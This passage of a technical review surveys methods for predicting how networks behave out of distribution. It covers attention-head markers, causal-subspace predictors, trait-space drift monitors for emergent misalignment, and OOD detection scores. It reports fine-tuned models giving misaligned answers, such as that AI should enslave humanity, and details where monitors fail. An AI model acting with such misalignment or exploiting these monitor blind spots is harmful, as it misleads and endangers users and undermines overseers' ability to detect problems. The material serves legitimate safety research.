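| Head A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Head B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Head C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.2, head A picks out the violations and head B picks out the other positions, so both track violations. Head C does neither at any threshold.

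A *hierarchical head* tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violating and non-violating positions. Properly nested strings have no violations, so the only in-distribution (ID) strings that count are those with the answer False. Having such a head on ID strings is an ID-only marker.

Almost all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. *Violation-detecting* heads always give more weight to violations. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the string has more closing than opening brackets overall, and otherwise give more weight to non-violating positions. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

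### How well the heads predicted the rule

No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule. For the 180 networks with two or three layers, Li and colleagues predicted that a network would follow the nested rule if it had at least one hierarchical head on ID data. They counted a network as nested if its OOD accuracy was above 50%. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 96% were nested, but only 68% of the nested networks had one. The other nested networks may follow the rule with nearly uniform attention, which earlier theoretical work showed is possible.

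Depth and weight decay also influence which rule a network learns, so the head might merely reflect the training settings. An appendix to the paper therefore compares three predictors on networks held out from the fitting, using the AUC:

| Predictor | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

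For the first column, Li and colleagues repeatedly fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. For the second, they held out all 30 networks with one combination of depth and weight decay. The general statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of weight near the end of the string. These are defined without reference to nesting, but a classifier has to learn how to interpret them from networks whose OOD behaviour is known.

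When a network's settings are familiar, a developer would do better to look them up than to use the activations. The drop to 0.54 is weaker evidence against relying on the settings than it seems. Networks in a held-out group differ only in their seeds and number of heads, and the number of heads had no significant effect on the rule, so the settings could hardly have predicted anything. The 0.73 is better evidence that the head carries information of its own. The 0.85 is somewhat inflated because a third of the networks had one layer and were easy to classify.

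### Forming English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models that turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because the two are the same word in every training sentence. The rules give different results on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives an ungrammatical question that begins with "Doesn't".

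All 79 models had perfect ID accuracy and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The marker was a head in the first three of six layers that, just before the model began the question, put more than 0.2 of its attention weight on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ID sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule out of distribution, and 85% of the models that followed this rule had such a head. In held-out tests, the AUC was 0.76.

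These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Predicting it only for models with the head would have been right about 72% of the time, so using the head improved accuracy only slightly.

Its meaning is also less clear than in the bracket task. On ID sentences, a head that picks out the first auxiliary produces the same weights as one that picks out the main clause's auxiliary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes this problem with an imaginary translation model. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to them may represent either the profession or the gender. The bracket heads are less ambiguous, because a network that only compares totals does not need to mark where the violations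 are.

### Removing the predictive heads

To test whether hierarchical heads cause the nested behaviour that they predict, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its weight equally over all earlier positions. Researchers call this kind of intervention an *ablation*. ID accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, but OOD behaviour changed considerably, in a direction that depended on the type of head:

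- Networks with violation-detecting heads became less nested, as one would expect if these heads help to carry out the rule.
- Networks with sign-matching heads became more nested, so these heads had been working against the behaviour that they predicted.

The pattern was the same when the researchers changed one head at a time, or replaced each head's weights with its average pattern.

However, this result comes from classifying heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on ID strings, ablation tended to make networks with either type less nested, possibly because a quarter of the heads that matched signs in distribution consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. A developer with only ID data would use the ID classification, and there is weaker evidence that this marker predicts OOD behaviour without causing it.

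In the English task, ablating the predictive heads changed OOD behaviour by less than one percentage point on average and left ID accuracy perfect. The heads therefore predicted which rule the model had learned, but did not noticeably help or hinder the model in applying it.

In the bracket task, the effects of ablating heads on ID and OOD accuracy were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A head that can be disabled without changing ID accuracy may therefore still affect OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that compensate for a disabled head on ID data but become unreliable under distribution shift.

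### When prediction without causation is fragile

Sign-matching heads could predict a model's OOD behavior without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure is behind both. Li and colleagues conjecture that the heads are either a side effect of learning the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on OOD strings. The heads can be used for prediction in either case, as long as they and the rule keep appearing together.

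*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar split in language models. Some directions in activation space help distinguish true from false statements across many domains, but shifting activations along them controls the model's behaviour less well than shifting them along domain-specific directions. One explanation it offers is that only the domain-specific directions influence the output, and the general ones are mixtures of them. The general directions would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

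This kind of signal becomes less reliable when something changes its link to the behaviour. For example, a new training method might produce sign-matching heads for reasons unrelated to nesting. Optimizing the signal is even riskier, because rewarding networks for having hierarchical heads could produce the heads without the nested rule. Agreement between a model's answers failed in this way when Khanbayov and Kurban used it as a training target.

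A component's causal role can change with the data, so causal evidence is not automatically more robust. The violation-detecting heads had little effect on ID accuracy but mattered on OOD strings. Ablating them on ID data would not have revealed this, although their attention pattern was already visible there.

### What the method needed

Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance. They needed the nested rule to define a violation, and they built the OOD strings to separate that rule from equal counts. The marker cannot identify rules that nobody thought of. It groups the 18 networks that judged by the first bracket with the equal-count networks, since neither group has a hierarchical head. Even a perfect marker would show only which rule a network had learned, not which one its designers intended.

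*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measures whether a model uses the same circuit, or internal reasoning process, across the subtasks of a task. In case studies, this consistency predicted several kinds of generalization, including to longer inputs and to new combinations of familiar parts. The method does not start from two competing rules, but the developer still has to choose the task and divide it into subtasks.

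The bracket study also needed many networks with known OOD behaviour. One could guess that networks with a head that tracks nesting would tend to follow the nested rule, but measuring how often they did required labelled networks. That frequency may not carry over to another population, because it also depends on how common the rule is. Suppose 50% of networks follow the nested rule in one population and 5% in another. With the recall given above and the same false-alarm rate in both, 96% of networks with the head would follow the rule in the first population and 56% in the second.

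Finally, the networks were tiny. The bracket networks had 53,000 to 153,000 parameters, and the English models had about 19 million. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, and they expect interpretable patterns to be harder to find outside artificial tasks.

### Causal features as predictors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted which of a language model's answers would be correct. They found that features which cause the model's answers were better predictors than other features. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

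Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, has three steps:

1. Name a quantity that a correct solution computes along the way. If the prompt asks whether an item costs between two given prices, one such quantity is whether the item costs more than the lower price.
2. Find the part of the activations that holds this quantity. The researchers copy a candidate part from one input (the source) into the model's run on another (the base), and adjust the candidate until the answer changes as the quantity implies it should.
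3. Use a new input as the source for several inputs that the model answers correctly. If the copied part reliably produces the implied answers, predict that the model's answer to the new input is correct.

In symbols, the copying step replaces the base activation $h_b$ with

$$h_b+RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace. If the subspace is the first of two coordinates, copying from a source of (3, 1) into a base of (−2, 5) gives (3, 5).

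The method needs unlabelled OOD inputs, so it is not an ID-only marker. Huang and colleagues tested it on ten shifts across five tasks, and it was the best predictor on eight. The table gives AUCs for five of the shifts. The third column shows the best of several confidence scores, and the fourth shows a linear probe on the last token of the prompt.

| Shift | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
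|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Chinese names in a story | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Different examples in a geography prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Misleading extra option in a multiple-choice question | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Reworded request to identify a book | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

The advantage of counterfactual simulation was largest where the shift lowered accuracy the most. In the geography task, the model names the country of a city after seeing two examples. With Vietnamese cities as examples, accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had AUCs of about 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence fell to 0.74, while the AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

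This is consistent with the bracket results, because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues chose shifts that leave the correct method unchanged, such as a new currency symbol, so an error often means a known mechanism failed to run. In the bracket task, the mechanism can run perfectly and still implement the wrong rule. If a network classifies strings by equal counts, its internal "True" signal for `)(()` may be as strong as for any training string, and counterfactual simulation would then predict that the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues did not test such a case.

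They also found parts of the activations that strongly controlled the answer but predicted its correctness poorly. These parts were in early layers and probably hold quantities that the model computes easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Tests on larger models

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied these methods to two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged, with a single Yes or No, whether each program was correct. The researchers predicted whether that verdict was right. They trained the predictors on programs in one language and tested them on the same language or another. The AUCs were:

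| Predictor | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on a whole layer | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Probe on the causal subspace | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

For Qwen, the causal subspace performed best in a new language. Random subspaces of the same size did much worse, so the advantage did not come from using fewer dimensions. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. The advantage on Qwen also disappeared when the task was to predict whether the program itself was correct.

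Even the successful predictors mostly recognized problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. Among programs for the same problem in a new language, every trained method had an AUC of only about 0.62 on Qwen. Predictors trained on Qwen's verdicts about programming puzzles did even worse on a different benchmark of more practical tasks, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

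The gpt-oss results also show that a subspace can control the verdict without predicting correctness. In some layers, copying the subspace changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on that subspace predicted correctness no better than a probe on a random subspace. In earlier layers, copying worked only 54% to 64% of the time, but the subspace was a better predictor. A developer therefore could not have found the most predictive layer by choosing the one with the most control over the verdict.

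None of these tests examines which of two rules a large model has learned. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It describes a competition in which entrants take an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved and predict, from the model's internals or outputs, whether it would also solve altered versions. In preliminary tests on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The organizers planned to present the results at a workshop in December 2026.

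## Drift along trait directions during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Some researchers try to detect this from how the model's activations shift during training.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose, as Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. The original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein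 (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Questions about ruling the world are out of distribution for a model being fine-tuned to write code, and its training loss is a poor predictor of how it will answer them.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 as a way to follow such changes inside the model. A persona vector is a trait direction, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a difference between two averages. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then prompt it to suppress the trait. They average the activations in each case and subtract:

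$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations strengthens the trait in the model's answers, and subtracting it weakens the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors also predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces.

Drift along a trait direction can be measured only if the direction keeps its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. Persona vectors extracted early in pretraining could still steer the same model after all its later training. That training was not deliberately harmful, though, so this is a less demanding test than fine-tuning on bad advice.

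### Trait-space monitoring

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, turned the idea into an alarm that uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. It has four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, give the model five system prompts that ask for a trait and five that ask for its opposite, each with the same 30 questions. Record the activations of one middle layer at the end of each input. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the trait direction $d_t$.
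2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations at the same layer. Call the average $\bar h^{(k)}$ at checkpoint $k$ and $\bar h^{(0)}$ before fine-tuning.
3. Compute the drift along each direction, as a fraction of the length of the original average:

$$\Delta_t^{(k)}=\frac{(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)})\cdot d_t}{\|\bar h^{(0)}\|}.$$

4. Feed the seven numbers to a regressor that estimates the share of misaligned answers, and raise an alarm if the estimate is above 6%.

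Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the harmlessness direction is (1, 0) and the power-seeking direction is (−0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average from (10, 2) to (8, 2), the harmlessness reading falls by 2/10.2, or about 0.20, and the power-seeking reading rises by 1.2/10.2, or about 0.12. Both change because the directions are not at right angles. The real directions overlap in the same way, so the seven readings are not independent measurements.

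The regressor has to learn how drift relates to misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four calibration datasets: insecure code, a mixture with some answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and harmless mathematics. At every checkpoint, the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100. They excluded refusals, stray code and incoherent text, then trained the regressor to predict the share of remaining answers that scored below 30.

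The method is therefore label-free only after setup. People chose the traits and edited the prompts that define them, and an AI judge labelled thousands of answers for the regressor. A developer can then check a new fine-tuning run without judging any of its answers.

### Results on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues tested the alarm on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on three datasets that the regressor had not seen, with three seeds per dataset. This gave 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The alarm missed four of the dangerous checkpoints and went off on five of the 251 safe ones.

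They fitted regressors to simpler inputs for comparison:

| Input to the regressor | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven directions found by principal component analysis | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Drift along the main axis of the trait readings | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
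| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the LoRA weights | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The size of the drift does not reliably predict misalignment, because harmless fine-tuning also moves the activations. A single axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation in the trait readings, but position on that axis is not a reliable predictor either. Two Llama runs had moved almost equally far along it, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. The choice of traits also matters, since directions for seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints.

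Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, the monitor had the same number of misses and false alarms as with all seven traits. With honesty alone, it missed only 2.8%. The most useful traits also differed between models. A reading should not be taken as a literal measure of dishonesty or ambition.

The error rates also depend on the regressor. The table's rows for the persona vector and principal component analysis use a linear regressor, while the other error rates above use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With a random forest, the persona vector missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints and the principal components missed 58.5%, though both had fewer false alarms than with the linear regressor. On the seven trait readings, a linear regressor missed 16.6% and had 21.1% false alarms.

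A further experiment compared fine-tuning on reckless stories about extreme sports with fine-tuning on cautious stories written for the same prompts. For Llama, the cautious stories led to 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but no misaligned answers. In this experiment, the alarm had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

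### How new were the datasets?

Two of the three held-out datasets consist of harmful professional or financial advice, and one of them includes medical advice, which the calibration data also contained. The third consists of number sequences with sinister associations. Fine-tuning on it never made any of the four models dangerous, and it supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The alarm went off on five of the 95 safe checkpoints from the two advice datasets (5.3%).

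When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it, the alarm missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. This is partly because the regressor, a random forest, averages outcomes from its calibration data, so it can't predict a rate higher than the highest rate in that data. Without the medical data, no Qwen or Gemma checkpoint in the calibration set exceeded 6%, so the alarm could never go off.

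However, the calibration data does not have to cover similar topics. When it included the reckless sports stories but none of the advice datasets, the alarm missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints on those datasets. A developer seems to need dangerous examples from the same model, which means deliberately making that model misbehave first.

### Warning time

The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs, both the estimated and the measured rate of misaligned answers eventually crossed 6%. With checkpoints ten training steps apart, the estimate crossed before the measured rate in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, for an average lead of 0.4 steps. On risky financial advice, the monitor gave an average of ten steps' warning for Llama but none for Mistral or Gemma.

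All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. They count as errors when each checkpoint is judged separately, but a developer who stopped training at that point would have been right to do so.

Testing the model's answers at every checkpoint would usually reveal the problem just as early. The monitor takes less computation, because the model only has to read 115 prompts, while the behavioural test requires it to generate 72 answers of up to 600 tokens and a judge to grade them. But calibrating the monitor for one model took 12 runs with 13 checkpoints each, or 156 behavioural tests. A developer planning fewer than 12 further runs of that length would do better to test every checkpoint directly. The monitor makes more sense for a company that fine-tunes the same model for many customers.

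### How many alarms would be true

Such a company would probably see far fewer dangerous checkpoints than this experiment did. Nearly half of the held-out checkpoints were dangerous, so 213 of the 218 alarms were true. If $\pi$ is the share of dangerous checkpoints, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous. With $m=1.8\%$ and $f=2.0\%$, the alarm catches about 98 of the 100 dangerous checkpoints, but also goes off on 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 98 of 296 alarms, about one in three, are true.

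This figure is uncertain because it depends on only five false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues' 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%. At the low end, 71% of alarms would be true, and at the high end, 18%. With the error rates from the extreme-sports test, about half would be true. The proportion could be higher if false alarms mostly occur in runs that are about to become dangerous, as they did here. But the 12 runs that stayed safe in the main test all used the same number sequences, which represent little of the variety of harmless data that customers would supply.

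An alarm that is right one time in three is accurate enough for deciding which checkpoints to test. The company would run 296 behavioural tests instead of 10,000 and miss about two dangerous checkpoints. An alarm with that accuracy would be a poor basis for automatically cancelling a customer's training run.

### New training methods and new models

These error rates also assume that a new run resembles the calibration runs. The table shows what happened to the random-forest monitor when it did not:

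| Change | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None (new datasets only) | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Trait prompts reworded | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| All weights fine-tuned instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), no calibration on it | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, no calibration on it | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after calibration on it | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100.0% | 0.0% |

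With LoRA, drift along the main axis built up over about 60 training steps. With full fine-tuning, drift levelled off by step 10, so the size of the drift no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. The regressor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its estimates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%. Nghiem and colleagues found that threshold using judged answers from the full fine-tuning runs, and a developer relying on the monitor would not have those answers.

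Long training runs cause false alarms. When the models were fine-tuned on harmless instructions for 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main axis went off at about 69% of checkpoints. Adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and adjusting the alarm for the number of steps reduced this to at most 2.8% for any model, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long harmful run.

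The last row of the table shows a more basic limit, which is that drift measures only change from the starting point. A model that is already misaligned when fine-tuning begins has a drift of zero. Recalibration did not solve this problem. With the danger level raised to 20% misaligned answers, for example, the monitor still missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and had 38% false alarms. A developer can use the method to look for damage from fine-tuning, but not to certify that the starting model is aligned.

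### What the readings respond to

Kaplan took the same seven readings on two other fine-tuned models, using Nghiem and colleagues' published code without the regressor. He trained each model on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were harmful. He then asked each model questions that test whether it declines resources or influence beyond what its task needs. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers. The changes in behaviour are relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

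| Harmful share of training answers | Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 points | −0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 points | −1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 points | −8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 points | −12.1 points |

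The internal reading closely tracked the model's behaviour when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have missed a change that the internal reading showed. The change would then have appeared in its answers if someone later switched reasoning off to save money. Testing with reasoning off also reveals the change, and doesn't require access to activations.

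But fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful content, and it did not make the model less aligned on these questions. Treating this shift as a sign of power-seeking would have raised a false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues' regressor may correct for some of this, since it was trained on harmless runs as well as harmful ones, but Kaplan did not test it. He recommends comparing each reading with that of a similar model fine-tuned on harmless data. Even then, small differences are weak evidence, because two runs that differed only in their seed could differ by about 20% of the full shift.

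*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with the original and doesn't need judged answers. The method subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts. It passes the difference through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, and removes features associated with writing style. The score is the squared length of what remains. A score far above that of a fine-tune known to be clean suggests harmful training data.

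On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. Harmful text did not appear in the model's outputs until 7.5% of the examples were harmful, even with a technique that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. But the AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 with a small LoRA adapter, and to about 0.82 on one of three other models.

In the main result, the gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.7 at 20%. A measure of harmful content should grow much more than that when the content increases twentyfold, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed to the gap. Even if the alarm correctly detects contaminated data, it may predict the model's behaviour poorly, because a model trained on 1% harmful examples may never give a harmful answer.

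### Signals from weights and gradients

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, report that signals from the training process did not consistently match behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and repeated the experiment with the two kinds of advice swapped. They measured the share of misaligned answers at regular intervals.

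Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had found a sharp turn in the path of the LoRA weights around the time misalignment appeared. To look for such turns, Rao and colleagues compared the weights $v_t$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and later:

$$c_t=\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

If the weights move in a straight line, from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0), then $c_t=-1$. If they turn at a right angle and go to (1, 1) instead, $c_t=0$, and if they go straight back, $c_t=1$. In the first phase, $c_t$ peaked around step 200, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases had several peaks each, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradients were generally smaller during training on safe advice, but their size had no clear spike marking the onset of misalignment either.

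This is weaker evidence against trait-space monitoring than it may seem, because the signals are different. The quantity $c_t$ shows whether the weights have changed direction, but not where they are heading, so a model could move in a straight line into misalignment with $c_t=-1$ throughout. Trait readings compare activations with directions that have a known relation to behaviour, and go through a regressor fitted to judged answers. The two papers' results on simple training signals are largely consistent, since Nghiem and colleagues also found that the training loss and the overall size of the LoRA weights each missed about half of the dangerous checkpoints.

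Another, more worrying result in the paper suggests that answer length could mislead any monitor of this kind. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the misaligned model, which stayed aligned even when training on risky advice resumed. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. If answer length can affect behaviour this much, it may also affect activations, and a regressor could learn to detect the style of harmful datasets instead of the harm. The extreme-sports test reduces this risk by using the same prompts for both kinds of story, but reckless and cautious stories may still differ in length or tone. Rao and colleagues studied only one model and mostly one dataset, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

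### Testing the checkpoints directly

Schreiber and Goldstein tested model outputs at intermediate checkpoints and used no internal signals. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. At each checkpoint, they compared the model's completions of 240 sentences with those of the same model fine-tuned on secure code. An AI judge scored the completions.

Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Nghiem and colleagues' largest models had 14 billion, so nobody has tested the trait monitor at the sizes where insecure code most reliably causes misalignment.

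The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In the seven combinations of model and seed where misalignment appeared, the model had acquired an average of 93% of the skill by the last checkpoint before it appeared, and at least 90% in five of the seven. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had at least 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, its last safe checkpoint with either seed. Stopping there would have avoided the misalignment and kept most of the skill. However, a checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, so some safe checkpoints may have been slightly misaligned.

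Early stopping worked much worse when models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the task learning, and none could reach 90% before this happened. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the task is too close to the behaviour the test measures. An accurate monitor would not remove this trade-off, because it could only show the developer when to stop.

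Researchers fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service had no access to intermediate checkpoints, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Customers of such a service also cannot read the model's activations, so only the company running the service can use trait monitoring.

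## Finding unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs

Trait-space monitoring judges a whole checkpoint. Developers may also want to know which individual inputs are risky, so that a person can check what the model does with them. An input can need checking for three different reasons:

- It is *unfamiliar* if it is far from the training data.
- It is *ambiguous* if rules that fit the training data disagree about it.
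- It is *failed* if the model acts wrongly on it.

An input can be unfamiliar without being ambiguous, and vice versa. The table gives examples from CoinRun, the game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

| Level and behaviour | Unfamiliar | Ambiguous | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background artwork, coin at the end; the agent gets it | yes | no | no |
| Usual artwork, coin on a ledge just before the end; the agent gets it | no | yes | no |
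| Usual artwork, coin at the end; the agent mistimes a jump and hits an enemy | no | no | yes |
| Usual artwork, coin halfway along; the agent runs past it | no | yes | yes |

A level with a moved coin is OOD, but it counts as familiar here because the coin takes up only a few pixels and the rest looks like a training level. For any new input, somebody could invent a rule that fits the training data and gives a different answer, so calling an input ambiguous is useful only if we count just the rules that a network might plausibly learn.

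### Measuring unfamiliarity

*OOD detection* gives each input a score for how unlike the training data it is. Many methods compare activations instead of raw inputs. A common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes into account how the activations normally vary. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, use a version that needs no labels. They record the activation vectors of ID inputs, compute their average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and score a new input with activations $z$ by

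$$S(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

An older version computes a separate average for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one, which requires ID labels.

Suppose a layer has two units. Each has an average activation of 5 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If an input's activations differ from the averages by $a$ and $b$, the score is

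$$S=\frac{a^2+b^2-2(0.8)ab}{1-0.8^2}.$$

Activations of (7, 7) score 4.4, and activations of (7, 3) score 40. The two points are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but the second doesn't fit the usual pattern. If the ID activations follow a bell curve, 99% of ID inputs score below 9.2, so a threshold at that value flags the second input but not the first.

### How well detection works

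Barkley and colleagues tested this score on features from DINOv3 image networks and Qwen3 language models, without fine-tuning either. The table gives the AUCs for telling OOD inputs from ID ones.

| Task | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3: six pairs of small-image datasets (average) | 0.977 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| DINOv3: ImageNet classes against similar new ones (SSB-hard) | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
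| DINOv3: ImageNet classes against other new ones (NINCO) | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| Qwen3: requests to an assistant, familiar against new kinds (CLINC150) | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3: film reviews against other text (SST) | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |

They also tested a more elaborate score by training a small diffusion model on the same features. On the two harder image tasks, the average gap between the two scores shrank from 0.093 with the smallest DINOv3 network to 0.005 with the largest, so the choice of score mattered less for larger networks. The evidence that scale improves detection is weaker for language. On film reviews, the much older BERT had an AUC of 0.965, higher than any Qwen3 model.

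The diffusion-based score takes about 5 milliseconds to compute with the largest Qwen3 model tested. A developer could therefore compute it before the model starts writing and use it to send unfamiliar requests elsewhere.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on smaller networks, all image classifiers, and found that none was best in every case. On convolutional networks, scores based on the raw outputs did best when the OOD images were similar to the training images, and scores based on the geometry of the features compared better when the images were less similar. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the best scores measured how poorly a few main directions reconstruct an input's features.

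They then tried to use eight measures of neural collapse, the compression of each class in activation space, to predict which scores would suit a new network. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. The predictor recommended about eight of the 22 scores for each network. The table shows how far each choice fell short of the best available score, in units of the paper's error measure.

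| OOD images | Best fixed score | Random shortlist | Predicted shortlist |
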